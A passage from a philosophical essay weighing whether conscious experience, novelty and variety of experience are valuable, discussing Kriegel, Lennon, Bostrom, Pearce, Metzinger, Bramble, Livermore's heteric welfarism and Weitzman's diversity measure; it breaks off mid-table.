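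The third premise is more doubtful. Chalmers's Vulcans want to advance science and help the people around them. Smithies denies that being driven towards a goal is enough, and Parfit's example of an addict who seeks a drug he doesn't find at all appealing suggests that Smithies is right about some drives. But a Vulcan physicist who consciously thinks her question important and spends her life on it is not much like the addict. Kriegel observes that caring about something can feel good, bad or neutral, so the definition of a Vulcan doesn't rule out caring. Perhaps caring depends on the capacity for feeling in some less obvious way, but that needs a separate argument. Smithies's case therefore seems to exclude Blobs, but it doesn't clearly exclude every Vulcan.

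If Vulcans' experiences are worth something to them, enough of them may outweigh any amount of happiness. Kriegel compares 900 years of bliss with an immortal Vulcan's life. If each of the Vulcan's years is worth even a little, her life eventually becomes worth more than the bliss, as the oyster's becomes worth more than Haydn's, yet Kriegel would choose the bliss at once. Hedonists can't easily press this objection, because they face the same problem. One could reply that each further year adds less value, but Kriegel asks why it should, given that Vulcans don't get bored. It would if the value lay in novelty, since an immortal Vulcan would presumably find less and less that was new to her.

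Smithies allows that consciousness may have intrinsic value even when it benefits nobody, just as a world full of plants may be better than one of bare rock. In the case of Lee's solitary creature, he thinks it is wonderful that consciousness exists there, but bad luck for the creature. Supporters of the exploration view can accept both reactions, because their view is about what makes the world better. But they must then answer the objection that nothing improves the world unless some individual gains from it.

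### Understanding and feeling

Even if consciousness as such is not good for us, some kinds of experience might be. Willem van der Deijl proposes that experiences of novelty and self-understanding are good for us in themselves, apart from any enjoyment they bring. Richard Kraut says the same of any experience that comes from realising our natural potential.

In *The Value of Cognitive Experience*, Lennon tests a related view by supposing that you lose all conscious thought and understanding halfway through dinner with friends. You still taste the wine, but you no longer get the jokes or follow the conversation. Your welfare seems to fall a long way, though not to zero. The simplest explanation is that thinking and understanding are good in themselves.

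Lennon rejects the view that thought is good in itself by comparing two imagined patients in comas. Sam experiences only random patches of colour, and Kim has only thoughts of random numerals. Neither wants, enjoys or dislikes anything. Kim's thoughts don't seem to make Kim any better off than Sam. Lennon concludes that thought is a precondition of other goods. Without it, you could enjoy the taste of a wine but not the fact that someone gave you the bottle to thank you for your teaching. You also couldn't care about a friend for her own sake, because you couldn't recognise that she has a mind of her own. Hedonists and preference theorists can both accept this account.

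It explains the dinner well, but Kim is a poor test of whether understanding is good in itself, because random numerals contain nothing to understand. A better test would be someone who follows a beautiful proof and feels nothing about it. In another of Kriegel's examples, two Vulcan physicists have the same experiences and equally good evidence for the same theory, which is true in one physicist's world and false in the other's. Kriegel judges that the physicist whose theory is true has the better life. If so, we value understanding partly for being right, which is not a feature of the experience.

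Shepherd holds that an experience has value in itself if and only if it contains an evaluation that is partly made up of feeling. He describes Koharu, a wine expert whose emotions have gone flat. She can still tell that a wine is superb, but tasting it is neither good nor bad for her. In another of his examples, Saanvi, who knows little about art, walks into a room of Rothko paintings and finds herself weeping. Shepherd thinks her experience is highly valuable, even though she makes no explicit judgement about the paintings.

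This allows more than hedonism does, because the feeling need not be plainly pleasant. Shepherd notes that nostalgia is partly painful, and that it is hard to say whether awe evaluates its object positively or negatively. But Saanvi's case is not a clear counterexample to hedonism. She may be enjoying her tears, and on an attitude theory of pleasure her experience is pleasant if she wants it for how it feels. A clear counterexample would be someone who is moved, wants the experience to stop and is still better off for having had it. The man at the eclipse may be such a person, but by the time he says he is glad, he is warm again and has a good story to tell, which may be why he is glad.

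### Finding out what an experience is like

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers choices such as whether to have a first child. Someone who has never been a parent can't know what it will be like for her, and it may change what she cares about, so she can't choose by comparing how the two futures would feel. Paul suggests she can instead decide whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like. Paul calls such discovery revelation, and thinks it can be worth having even if the experience is unpleasant.

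The value of revelation lies in knowing what an experience is like, not in having the experience. A woman who has never eaten durian, a pungent tropical fruit, cannot learn its taste from a description. If she eats it and immediately forgets the taste, she has had the experience but kept none of the knowledge.

However, such knowledge is not obviously good for its own sake. It is often useful, as when someone who has lost a husband knows how to comfort a new widow. Smithies observes that random trivia does him no good unless it satisfies his curiosity or some other desire. The same seems true of learning exactly how a particular pebble feels in a shoe. So revelation may benefit people mainly because they want it, which is how a preference theorist would explain its value.

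### The psychologically rich life

Psychologists usually describe a good life as happy or meaningful. In *A psychologically rich life* (2022), Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate proposed a third kind, one of varied, interesting experiences that change a person's perspective. Researchers measure it with the self-report scale from *The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire* (Oishi, Choi and colleagues, 2019). According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Psychologically Rich Life*, people's self-reports agreed reliably with other people's reports about them, and richness was statistically distinct from happiness and meaning.

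In a study described in the same summary, people in the United States, Germany, Norway, Portugal, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and Angola had to choose one kind of life as their ideal. Depending on the country, between 6.7% and 16.8% chose the rich life over a happy or meaningful one. The others may still have valued richness. The British Psychological Society notes that when participants could pick features of their ideal life from a list, they chose some from all three kinds.

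Oishi and his colleagues also asked people what they most regretted and how undoing it would have changed their lives. Scientific American reports that 35% of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer, 37.4% said more meaningful and 27.6% said happier. About 28% of the Americans said their lives would have been richer. One participant regretted not going to a four-year college and missing some interesting experiences there.

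Kashdan, in *Psychological Richness*, is sceptical, although he has spent his career studying curiosity. He reports that people describing an ideal life in their own words mentioned things such as family, money and peace, and that richness mostly came up once researchers supplied a checklist. He also cites a draft reanalysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which the original questionnaire items split into four or five groups instead of measuring a single thing, with novelty and boredom in separate groups. An item about having had many difficult experiences was barely related to the rest, though the final 17-item version omits it. The reanalysis did find that richness was distinct from the personality trait of openness to experience.

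Even a questionnaire without these problems would not settle whether richness is good in itself, because people can want things that do them no good, and someone may choose a rich life because she expects to enjoy it. The low shares don't prove that richness is worthless either. Kashdan imagines a monk who has spent decades in one stone room, feeling mostly contentment. An adventurer may value upheaval, but that doesn't show that the monk has missed anything.

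The draft's critics add that, on the researchers' definition, starvation, war or a relative's death would count as good if it was interesting and changed someone's outlook. Defenders can reply that an experience may be good in one way and terrible overall. A bereaved woman may come to see her life more accurately and still be much worse off. But neither the survey of ideal lives nor the study of regrets separates the value of a new perspective from the later benefits it brings, so neither shows whether the perspective is good in itself.

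## Exploring conscious states as a goal

Kashdan's monk, content for decades in one stone room, may have missed nothing, but the world might still lack something if everyone lived as he does. Several writers think it would, or at least that a civilisation should extend conscious experience well beyond what anyone has had so far. They disagree about whether to increase the number of minds, the variety of experience, its intensity or our knowledge. Most of them also want this growth for the sake of something else.

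### The principle of plenitude

The oldest argument for variety comes from Plato's *Timaeus*, where it explains why the world exists. The creator is good, so he does not begrudge existence to anything that could have it. After making the immortal beings, he tells lesser gods to make mortal ones, because the universe would be incomplete without every kind of living creature. The historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy named this the principle of plenitude in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). He used the name both for the claim that the universe contains every possible kind of living thing and for claims that later writers drew from the same premises, such as that "the world is the better, the more things it contains".

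The first claim is about what exists, and the second is about what is good. If the universe already contains every possible kind of being, nobody can add a new kind, so only the second claim gives anyone a reason to create something.

Plato's argument gives the second claim little support. He thought of the good as complete in itself and in need of nothing. A perfect being would therefore lose nothing if there were no world, and imperfect creatures would add nothing to the goodness that already existed. Lovejoy says that Plato tacitly assumed that the existence of many imperfect things is desirable in itself, and that he needed this assumption to conclude that such a being must create. But that assumption is the point in dispute. It also applies to things of every kind, whatever their worth. Plato's Ideas, the eternal patterns that things in the world copy, include patterns for paltry, ridiculous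 and disgusting things, so a complete world would have to contain those too.

Leibniz brought the principle closer to experience. He held that the world consists of simple substances called monads, each of which represents the whole universe from its own point of view, much as a city looks different from each side. He believed this arrangement produces the greatest possible variety, and through it the greatest possible perfection. He also thought that not everything possible can exist together, because some things exclude others. Experiences might not exclude one another in this way, because one mind can have the experience of living in a world without war while others are fighting. But they compete for time and resources, so anyone who wants to realise all of them has to decide which should come first.

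For a long time, few people drew practical conclusions from the principle. Many Enlightenment writers thought that religion, morals and art should be the same for everyone, and Samuel Johnson advised poets not to count the streaks on a tulip. The Romantics came to see diversity as itself part of excellence. If God shows his goodness by creating endlessly, people can imitate him by adding something new to the world. Lovejoy considered this one of the most profound changes of values in the history of thought. Peter Stanlis, who introduced a later edition of Lovejoy's book, attributes the loss of faith in the old picture to Romantic idealism, Darwin and Einstein. If there is no creator to imitate, we need another reason to want variety.

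### Searching for better ways to live

In *Transhumanist Values*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argues for exploring ways of living, feeling and thinking that are beyond current human abilities. Chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions or philosophy, and we have no reason to think human minds are free of similar limits. What we can experience now is probably a tiny part of what is physically possible. Some animals navigate by sonar or sense magnetic fields, and people might acquire senses that no animal has. Some of these unfamiliar ways of living may be extremely valuable, which gives us a reason to find out. Bostrom calls this exploration the core value of transhumanism, a movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human biological limits. He uses the word "posthuman" for beings with vastly greater capacities than ours.

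Bostrom uses David Lewis's theory of value to explain why we should care about what posthumans would value. On this theory, something is a value for you if you would want to want it were you perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. In this sense, a woman deaf from birth may already value music. Posthuman goods may likewise be among our own values, though we can't yet appreciate them.

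This is a theory of idealised preferences, so Rosati's worry about how much the necessary knowledge would change a person applies here too. Bostrom recommends exploring carefully and in small steps. That helps somewhat, because someone who has gained one new sense is still well placed to judge whether she wants another. But many small steps could still leave her in a state she would have rejected at the start.

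Bostrom's argument treats exploration as a search. Suppose a civilisation tries a thousand unfamiliar ways of living and finds that 990 are worse than ours and ten are better. The search succeeds once the civilisation identifies the best of the ten, and everyone could then adopt it. Someone who valued range for its own sake would want to keep all ten, and perhaps some of the others. The possibility of finding something precious is a good reason to search, but not a reason to preserve everything we find.

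Other values also limit the search. Human extinction would end it, so Bostrom puts preventing extinction first. He thinks that ideally everyone should have the opportunity to become posthuman, partly because this might increase the range of experience that people explore, but also because it would be fairer and relieve suffering. He imagines someone painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with six billion new people much like them, and says we should strongly resist this. A civilisation that cared only about the range of experience would not object to the killing itself, and might welcome it if the replacements were more varied.

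Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", excerpted in *“Letter from Utopia” and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media*, describes a different kind of growth, in how good experience could become. A posthuman tells a present-day reader that if the reader's best moment is eight kilometres above his ordinary state, the posthuman's own life is a million light years above it. A future in which everyone had exactly the same sublime experience would fulfil the posthuman's promise.

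### Mapping the state-space of consciousness

In *David Pearce on the Long-Term Future of Consciousness*, an extract from his 2008 diary, the British philosopher David Pearce wants new kinds of experience in order to understand the world. He writes of exploring the state-space of consciousness, the set of all possible experiences. We can picture it as a map on which each point is an experience and similar experiences lie close together.

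Pearce argues that reasoning alone can't reveal what an experience is like. A deaf genius can't work out how music sounds, and nobody can learn what it is like to be a bat without experiencing echolocation. The nerve cells involved in sight and those involved in hearing differ only slightly in their chemistry, so other slight changes might produce experiences as different from sight and sound as those are from each other. Pearce thinks that how such experiences feel is as much a fact about nature as the atomic mass of gold. Physics can describe the structure of the world, but to learn these facts we would need to have the experiences ourselves, perhaps by altering the genes of some of our nerve cells.

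Pearce imagines a sceptic asking why anyone should care about new "tickles". He replies that a civilisation of intelligent bats might equally dismiss the first specks of colour one of them saw. Colour experience became informative only because evolution put it to use over millions of years, and a new kind of experience might eventually support new arts and new languages of thought.

The reply shows that an apparently trivial sensation can lead to something important, but not that the sensation is worth having when it doesn't. Pearce says that many altered states are "dross", like much of ordinary life, so he is not claiming that every conscious state is worth experiencing for its own sake.

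Pearce also accepts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and supposes that advanced civilisations in other branches already have experiences that are alien to us. His reason for exploring would remain, because we would still not know what those experiences are like. Our efforts would be unnecessary only if all that mattered were that each experience occur somewhere.

He also puts ending suffering before exploration. He doubts that people can responsibly experiment on themselves with drugs until genetic changes have made their well-being secure. He expects exploration to bring many discoveries about consciousness, but he calls the transition to lasting happiness "ethically all-important".

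The Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies the structure of conscious experience, has a more hedonistic reason for mapping conscious states. Its researchers hold that every experience, however strange, has some valence, just as every physical object has a temperature. They argue that a theory of value should apply to deep meditation and the effects of powerful drugs such as DMT, in the same way that a theory of physics has to work outside room temperature. Andrés Gómez Emilsson, one of the institute's founders, recommends working to prevent the worst experiences and finding ways to raise people's ordinary well-being and reach the best states safely.

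Their demand on theories of value is reasonable, although these states are hard to use as tests because people have great trouble describing them. The demand also gives exploration a purpose, which is to find where extreme bliss and extreme suffering lie. On this approach, a strange experience with no pleasure or pain would be useful as data, but there would be little reason to repeat it.

### What makes a state desirable

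The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger asks which states of consciousness are good. Big Think lists three conditions from his book *The Ego Tunnel*. A desirable state should minimise suffering in humans and all other beings that can suffer. It should ideally offer some insight or new knowledge, and it should lead to behaviour that makes valuable types of experience more likely in future.

These conditions don't require variety. Someone who spent every morning in the same calm, attentive state could meet all of them if she kept learning from it and became kinder to others. The third condition also refers to valuable types of experience without specifying what makes them valuable, so we have to rely mostly on the other two.

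Metzinger gives particular weight to suffering, and complains that philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists have largely ignored it (Metzinger, 2017). According to Clark's *Consciousness Revolutions*, a review of *The Ego Tunnel*, Metzinger thinks we shouldn't build conscious machines unless we can be sure that they won't suffer. Exploration matters in his ethics mainly as a freedom. Clark explains that each brain has an untapped potential for millions of different conscious states, and that being free to explore them is part of a person's autonomy. But one person's right to explore these states does not give anyone else a reason to make sure they are explored.

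The condition about insight needs care, because a state can feel like knowledge without being knowledge. Metzinger and Jennifer Windt call confusing the two the "E-fallacy". For example, a man who has taken LSD may feel certain that he has grasped the purpose of the universe and be wrong. He has learned what it is like to be in that state, but not necessarily anything else. The same caution applies to Pearce's hopes.

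Metzinger wants societies to develop a *Bewusstseinskultur*, or consciousness culture, which would involve using evidence to decide which experiences to promote and which to prevent. In *The Concept of a Bewusstseinskultur*, Fink (2018) compares two drugs for surgery to illustrate why experiences themselves matter. Both paralyse the patient. Drug A also prevents consciousness, whereas drug B only prevents her from forming memories, so she may lie awake in pain and terror and recall nothing afterwards. She will function equally well after either drug, but giving her B would be terrible.

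Fink doubts that most experiences have such a predictable value. He imagines a man who enjoys a tune that his twin can't stand because it gives the twin a nauseating taste of nasal mucus and pencil lead. Even when two people have the same experience, such as the taste of cauliflower, one may love it and the other hate it. People with pain asymbolia feel pain but don't find it bad. Fink concludes that a society can justify strong rules about the causes of experiences that nearly everyone finds bad, such as panic, but should help people make their own choices about experiences whose value varies. This seems sensible, and it means that no committee could draw up a full list of the experiences worth having.

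### Musk's scope and scale

In a 2023 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, transcribed by VoiceTube, the businessman Elon Musk said that we don't know the meaning of life, but that expanding the "scope and scale of consciousness", both digital and biological, would make us better at knowing which questions to ask about the universe. Musk Wiki's *Curiosity and truth-seeking* reports that he called this a philosophy of curiosity. Fortune (2024) quotes him similarly saying that expanding consciousness helps us understand the nature of the universe. In both statements, the reason to expand consciousness is to increase understanding. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*, says Musk's companies are based on the idea that humans may be the only intelligent life in the universe. If so, our extinction would end all attempts to understand it.

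If scale is the amount of consciousness and scope is its range, a billion identical minds would add to the scale but not the scope. They would also ask identical questions, so they would not help Musk much. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, gave Fridman a different reason for wanting more people. As Fortune reports, he would like a trillion people to live in the solar system, because there would then be a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins alive at any time. On this argument, more minds are better because exceptional people are rare, with only one Einstein per billion people. The argument would be much weaker if we could produce an Einstein whenever we wanted one.

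If understanding is the goal, it is also unclear why the minds have to be conscious. A machine that felt nothing might answer most questions about the universe equally well, though by Pearce's argument it would not know what any experience is like.

Musk has also suggested that an AI could maximise what he called "neurotransmitter tonnage". Gizmodo interprets this as a poetic term for the total amount of human consciousness, satisfaction or meaningful life. But a future could contain a great deal of consciousness and very little satisfaction. The literal mass of neurotransmitters is a poor measure of either, because a terrified brain also uses neurotransmitters and a digital mind may use none.

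### The pure exploration view

Pearce, Bostrom, Metzinger and Musk all want exploration or growth mainly for the sake of something else. The pure exploration view holds that the first occurrence of any type of experience makes the world better in one way, simply because it is new. This view resembles the principle of plenitude, applied to experiences instead of living things.

If each new type of experience counts equally, trivial variations can count for a great deal. A screen divided into twenty squares, each in one of a hundred shades of grey that a viewer can tell apart, can show 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, different pictures. If each picture gives the viewer a slightly different experience and takes one second to see, a billion billion minds could divide the pictures among themselves and each have a new experience every second for about 300 trillion years. By this count, they would do better than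 a civilisation that spent the same time on music and friendship but occasionally repeated itself.

A defender's natural reply is that a new experience adds little when it closely resembles earlier ones, which requires some measure of how alike two experiences are. But being very different from everything else doesn't make an experience worth having. Suppose the patient who gets drug B feels a kind of terror that nobody has ever felt. Neither she nor anyone else will remember it, so her terror adds nothing to human knowledge. On the pure view, something good has still happened, which is very hard to believe.

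The defender might say that the novelty was good but the suffering outweighed it. Suppose that each very different new experience adds 3 to the value of the world, and that the patient's terror subtracts 50. The operation is then bad overall, as it should be. But if the twin's nausea subtracts only 2 and nobody has had that exact nausea before, the world is better by 1 because he felt it. A civilisation would have reason to invent thousands of very different kinds of mild nausea and make someone feel each one. The problem is worse when the suffering is more severe.

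Followers of Leibniz defended unpleasant variety in another way. According to Lovejoy, they pictured God as an artist who fills every part of the canvas and accepts some disharmony for the sake of richness. A dark patch can improve a painting because the viewer sees it next to the light ones, but no human being can view everyone's experiences together, and the patient has only her own. Even if God could see the whole, the patient could still reasonably object to suffering for the sake of its richness.

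Experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant are a less decisive test. Lennon's patient Sam, who sees random patches of colour while in a coma and doesn't care about them, might see a colour nobody has seen before. Pearce says people might sacrifice a lot to see a new colour, but they would be curious about it and would probably enjoy it, unlike Sam. It is hard to see what the world gains from Sam's experience, though someone who thinks it gains a little isn't obviously mistaken.

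### Which experiences count

Someone who wants to avoid these results has to say which experiences are worth realising, and each obvious answer relies on another theory of value. If only pleasant experiences count, the frightened man watching the eclipse may have added nothing, although he was glad afterwards that he went. If the experiences that count are those people would want once fully acquainted with them, as Lewis's theory suggests, his may count, but the view has the same difficulties as theories of idealised preferences. If an experience has to provide insight, a first taste of mango may not qualify, however delicious.

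So exploration can't fully explain what makes experiences good. It is more plausible as a claim about how their value combines, namely that the range of good experiences matters as well as the amount. MacAskill's draft theory has this form. Hedonists and preference theorists could each accept a version while still disagreeing about which experiences to include.

Fink's cases show that specifying the right types may not be enough. An ordinary patient and a patient with pain asymbolia might have the same sensation, but only the ordinary patient would mind it. A felt-quality theorist could answer that cauliflower tastes different to someone who loves it. But if an attitude theory is right, as Parfit thought, we can't give each type a fixed value and count it as explored the first time it occurs. If we did, a civilisation whose only cauliflower eater detested it would have no further reason to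 let someone who might love it try it.

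## New and repeated experiences

If the range of good experiences matters as well as the amount, a good experience should add less when there has already been one just like it. This might be true within a single life, so that a woman's thousandth cup of coffee adds less to her welfare than her first, even if she enjoys it just as much. It might also be true across lives, so that her cup adds less to the world because a stranger is enjoying an identical one. The first claim is about welfare and the second is about the value of a world, and someone can accept either without the other.

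### Repeated pleasures within one life

The philosopher Fred Feldman imagined a man called Porky who spends all his time in a pigsty, getting great pleasure from sexual activities with the pigs. Porky has no friends and knows nothing interesting, but he is never ill, lonely or bored. Porky's life, however long, doesn't seem to go well compared with an ordinary human life.

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, argues that hedonists don't have to accept, as some do, that Porky is doing well. He suggests that the pleasures of love, learning and art may be much more pleasant than bodily ones, and that we underrate them because they build up slowly and keep our attention on other things. He also claims that purely repeated pleasures, which bring no qualitatively new pleasantness into a person's life, add nothing in themselves to how well that life goes as a whole. Heathwood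 objected that Porky could visit different farms and move on to other animals. Bramble replied that Porky doesn't care about the scenery or about the pigs as individuals, so he would mostly be finding new ways to get the same pleasures.

This claim would also settle the choice between Haydn and the oyster. The oyster's mild pleasure never changes, so its total value would soon stop growing and never reach Haydn's.

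Bramble holds that a pleasure is good for us in itself only if it is new in some way, but people seem to gain something from familiar pleasures too. He considers a woman who enjoys her coffee every morning, and his own delight at the scent of a gardenia he has smelled a hundred times. He answers that many such pleasures are subtly new, because the company or the conversation has changed. The rest may still be useful, since they relax us and keep us going until something new comes along. Neither answer covers a patient who can't form new memories and hears the same song every afternoon with the same delight, if the song has no further effect on her. On Bramble's view, only the first afternoon did her any good, which is hard to believe.

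Timmerman and Pereira (2019), in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*, raise a dilemma about whether repeated pains count. If they do and repeated pleasures don't, the view treats pleasure and pain very differently and has implausible implications about how to maximise well-being. For example, a retired woman might love every day of her life but have no new pleasures left to discover. If her knee aches each morning, the view implies that every further day makes her life worse. If repeated pains don't count either, a life of eternal pleasure can be no better than one of eternal suffering. Two people might live identical lives until they are eighty, by which time each has felt a certain delight and a certain agony. If one then feels only that delight for ever and the other only that agony, the view implies that their lives are equally good. Timmerman and Pereira conclude that we should reject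 the claim that repeated pleasures don't count, although a hedonist who does so loses this reply to the case of Porky.

A milder claim is that repeated pleasures still add something, but less each time. Suppose a pleasure that recurs once a year is worth 10 the first time and 10% less each time after that. The yearly values are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, and their sum approaches 100 without reaching it. The patient now gains something every afternoon until her death, and the oyster still never catches up with Haydn. But if the woman's knee pain lowers her welfare by a constant 1 each year, then from the twenty-third year each further year makes her life worse. We could say that a repeated pleasure is always worth at least some fixed amount, but then the oyster again overtakes Haydn if it lives long enough. So the milder claim is more believable than Bramble's, but it can't avoid both problems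 unless repeated pains also matter less each time.

### One experience or two

Suppose someone makes an atom-for-atom copy of the brain of a man in severe pain. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether there are now two painful experiences or one produced by both brains. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. His question is about the number of experiences, not the number of people.

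If Unification is true, making the copy adds no pain, so a hedonist has no objection to it. Torturing somebody into a state that another brain is already in would add no pain either. Bostrom finds this far-fetched, and he argues that the implications are even less plausible if the universe is infinite, as he thought quite likely. Random processes would then almost certainly produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere. On Unification, every possible human experience would exist whatever we did, so we could never cause or prevent any pain.

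Unification would also make it harder to learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some people with faulty instruments measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 degrees above absolute zero when it is really 2.7. We trust a reading of 2.7 because such mistakes are rare. But if identical experiences counted only once, there would be as many experiences of reading 3.1 as of reading 2.7, and we could no longer trust a reading of 2.7 for that reason.

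Arnold Zuboff was the only philosopher Bostrom could find who had defended Unification. In *One self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines that surgeons exchange your body and your duplicate's bit by bit while you both lie unconscious. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that one person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that there are two lumps of brain matter throughout, each with its own experience, whoever ends up where. This seems right, because the puzzle is about where a person goes, and one person might have two experiences at once.

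It can be hard to say when a second experience begins. Bostrom imagines a conscious program running on a computer made of copper wires, each of which is then split lengthwise. He argues that the second experience begins when someone inserts insulation between the halves, because only then could they respond differently to different inputs. Drawing an imaginary line down the middle of each wire doesn't create a second experience, and neither does separating the halves once they are insulated. He also argues that if the insulation is imperfect, the number of experiences may not be a whole number. Adding up the pleasure of digital minds may therefore require examining the hardware as well as the programs.

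If Duplication is true, there are two experiences, but it doesn't follow that two are worth twice as much as one. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai asks us to suppose that we live in one of a hundred identical simulations, which run separately and never diverge. The organisation that runs them is short of money. It can either shut down ninety-nine or take a gamble with a 1% chance of saving all hundred and a 99% chance of losing them all. On average one simulation survives either way, but Dai prefers to keep one for certain, because extra identical copies don't seem to add much.

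Many people would probably agree, but perhaps not because the copies are identical. Accepting a 99% chance of losing everyone would still seem reckless if the hundred simulations contained a hundred quite different populations. A commenter on Dai's post finds it more reasonable to be indifferent between the two options if somebody else will keep fifty more copies running whatever happens. This suggests that the fear of losing everything explains much of the original preference.

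Unification would be a poor foundation for valuing variety anyway. In replies to comments on the Forethought draft, MacAskill works out that if we combine it with the total view, an exact copy of a blissful life adds nothing, but a copy with a background object in a slightly different colour adds as much as the original. As with the screen of grey squares, trivial variations would count for far too much, and the best future would be very nearly a monoculture.

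### The best moment, for ever

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a mind with almost all human values except boredom, by which he meant our desire not to do the same thing over and over. It spends the rest of time replaying a single experience that it has made as good as possible. MacAskill quotes the case in his replies to comments on the Forethought draft and reports an answer from the researcher Katja Grace, who says it doesn't seem very hard to specify a future much better than this one.

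Yudkowsky used the case to argue that leaving out a single human value could ruin the future, and Grace's answer bears on how likely that is. A mind that wanted a thousand different experiences would already avoid the replay. But she doesn't deny that the replay would be a terrible waste, so her answer is no reason to think repetition is harmless.

It is less clear why the replay is a waste. Nobody in it is bored, just as nobody is bored in the billion copies of one happy life. But the replay leaves out friendship, learning and progress, so someone might condemn it without objecting to repetition itself.

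MacAskill uses a similar case about a single life. You can either live for an extremely long time and have a wide range of wonderful experiences, or repeat your single best moment again and again. He thinks many people would not choose the repetition, even leaving boredom aside. Utilitarians often say that the boundaries between people aren't morally fundamental, so if they want variety within a life, they should want it across lives too.

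The argument has some force against a utilitarian who shares that preference about her own life. But the same premise can support the opposite conclusion. If the boundaries between people don't matter, perhaps we should value each moment separately, whoever has it, and then repeating the best moment is the right choice for one life as well. The cases also differ in that I am better off for choosing a varied life, or at least I may think so, while there may be no one who gains from a varied population.

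### Copied Colonies

Livermore (2024), in *Valuing Diversity*, holds that variety matters even if nobody gains from it. He calls his view heteric welfarism, from the Greek word for "different", and contrasts it with "homic" views, on which variety makes no difference. A heteric welfarist thinks a world with more varied experiences is better, other things being equal, and considers this variety alongside the amount of well-being and how equally people share it. On this view, the variety of genes, species or landscapes matters only through its effects on experience.

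He supports the view with a case about a society that is sending ships to other stars. Each ship carries frozen embryos and will permanently house about a million people at a time. Robots will raise the first generation, who will then have families of their own. Under the Identical Plan, the society splits one set of a million embryos, so that every ship carries genetically the same people. Under the Unique Plan, every ship carries different people, but the society can't build as many ships. Suppose it can build 1,000 identical colonies or 800 unique ones. If every life is worth 50, the first generations have a total welfare of 50 billion under the Identical Plan and 40 billion under the Unique Plan.

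Livermore sets aside the obvious reasons to prefer the Unique Plan that don't depend on variety being valuable in itself. A disaster that destroyed one colony might destroy all its copies, so he stipulates that the Identical Plan produces more colonies even after allowing for this risk. Colonists might also find their projects pointless if they knew that people in other colonies were doing nearly the same things, so he stipulates that they don't care. Someone could say that they ought to care, so he measures welfare by pleasure or by what people actually want, and not by what they would want on reflection. Finally, he assumes that welfare is equally distributed under both plans, that the colonies stay very similar over time, and that one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for any particular person.

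Those who still prefer the Unique Plan presumably think that variety itself has value. The case is a better test than Yudkowsky's, because people in every colony have friends, learn things and bring up children. Its weakest point is that readers may not fully accept the stipulations. Identical twins often lead different lives, and a single early death could send two colonies in different directions. A reader who doubts that the colonies would stay alike will imagine more variety than Livermore allows, and will probably overrate the Identical Plan as a result. A reader who still worries about a disaster that kills every copy will underrate it. It is hard to say which error is more common, so the preference is some, but not strong, evidence for valuing variety.

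Livermore also compares variety with population size. The total view favours more lives, not just better ones, and heteric welfarism favours more kinds of experience. He calls both views "affirming". The comparison seems less persuasive than the case, because an extra happy life adds welfare, but making a population more varied may not.

Heteric welfarism also violates two principles that most welfarists accept. The first is that two worlds are equally good if everyone has the same welfare in both. The second is that a world is better if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. On Livermore's view, a change that raises Ann's welfare from 50 to 51 and harms nobody can make the world worse if it makes her life too much like everyone else's. He notes that egalitarians face a similar complaint. He accepts both principles when comparing equally varied worlds, and counts only the variety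 of good experiences.

### How different is different?

To compare how varied two worlds are, Livermore prefers a measure developed by the economist Martin Weitzman, which uses the distance between each pair of things. The alternative is to divide experiences into types and count them, but then an ant and a monkey would add no more variety than two species of ant, and efforts to sort people into types have done a great deal of harm. As an example of Weitzman's measure, the distances among swimming in a lake, swimming in the sea and sailing might be 2 between the two kinds of swimming, 5 between sea swimming and sailing, and 6 between lake swimming and sailing.

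As Livermore describes the measure, we start with any experience, repeatedly add the remaining experience nearest to any already included, and sum the distances. If we start with lake swimming, we first add sea swimming, at a distance of 2, and then sailing, which is 5 from sea swimming, so the total is 7. We get the same total wherever we start.

Weitzman's own definition, as economists usually state it, is different. We remove one experience, find the diversity of the others, and add the distance from the removed experience to its nearest neighbour among them. We do this for each experience in turn and keep the largest result. For a set of experiences S, this gives:

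V(S) = the largest value, over every x in S, of V(S without x) + d(x, S without x)

Here d is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and the diversity of a pair is the distance between its members. In our example:

- If we remove lake swimming, we get 5 + 2 = 7.
- If we remove sea swimming, we get 6 + 2 = 8.
- If we remove sailing, we get 2 + 5 = 7.

The diversity is therefore 8, not 7. For three things, the two methods agree only when the two largest distances are equal. They are always equal if we measure the distance between species by the time since their last common ancestor, but we have no reason to expect this of experiences.

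The difference matters because Livermore's definition can count a new experience as a loss. Suppose three experiences are each 6 apart, so both definitions give a total of 12. A fourth experience then blends them and is 3 away from each. The total falls to 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 under Livermore's definition but rises to 12 + 3 = 15 under Weitzman's. A view that values variety should surely use Weitzman's definition, and nothing else in heteric welfarism seems to depend on Livermore's simpler one.

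Neither method accounts for how often an experience occurs, because an exact repeat is at a distance of 0 from the original. If a billion people swim in lakes and one person goes sailing, the world is as diverse as it would be if half of them sailed. The repeats still add welfare, but no variety. A heteric welfarist who dislikes this result could use a measure like those of some ecologists, which also depend on how evenly a population is spread across types.

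The main difficulty is measuring the distances between experiences. Livermore thinks we can at least rank some of them, since two horses' experiences are closer than a horse's and a cat's, and those are closer than a horse's and an octopus's. That seems plausible, but adding up the distances requires numbers, and nobody knows how to get them.

### Counting experiences or counting lives

We also have to decide what to compare. Livermore describes two worlds in which three people each have three experiences, drawn from X, Y and Z.

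| | Left World: Abe | Left World: Betty | Left World: Caleb | Right World: Abe | Right World: Betty | Right World: Caleb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time 1 | X | X | X | X | X | X |
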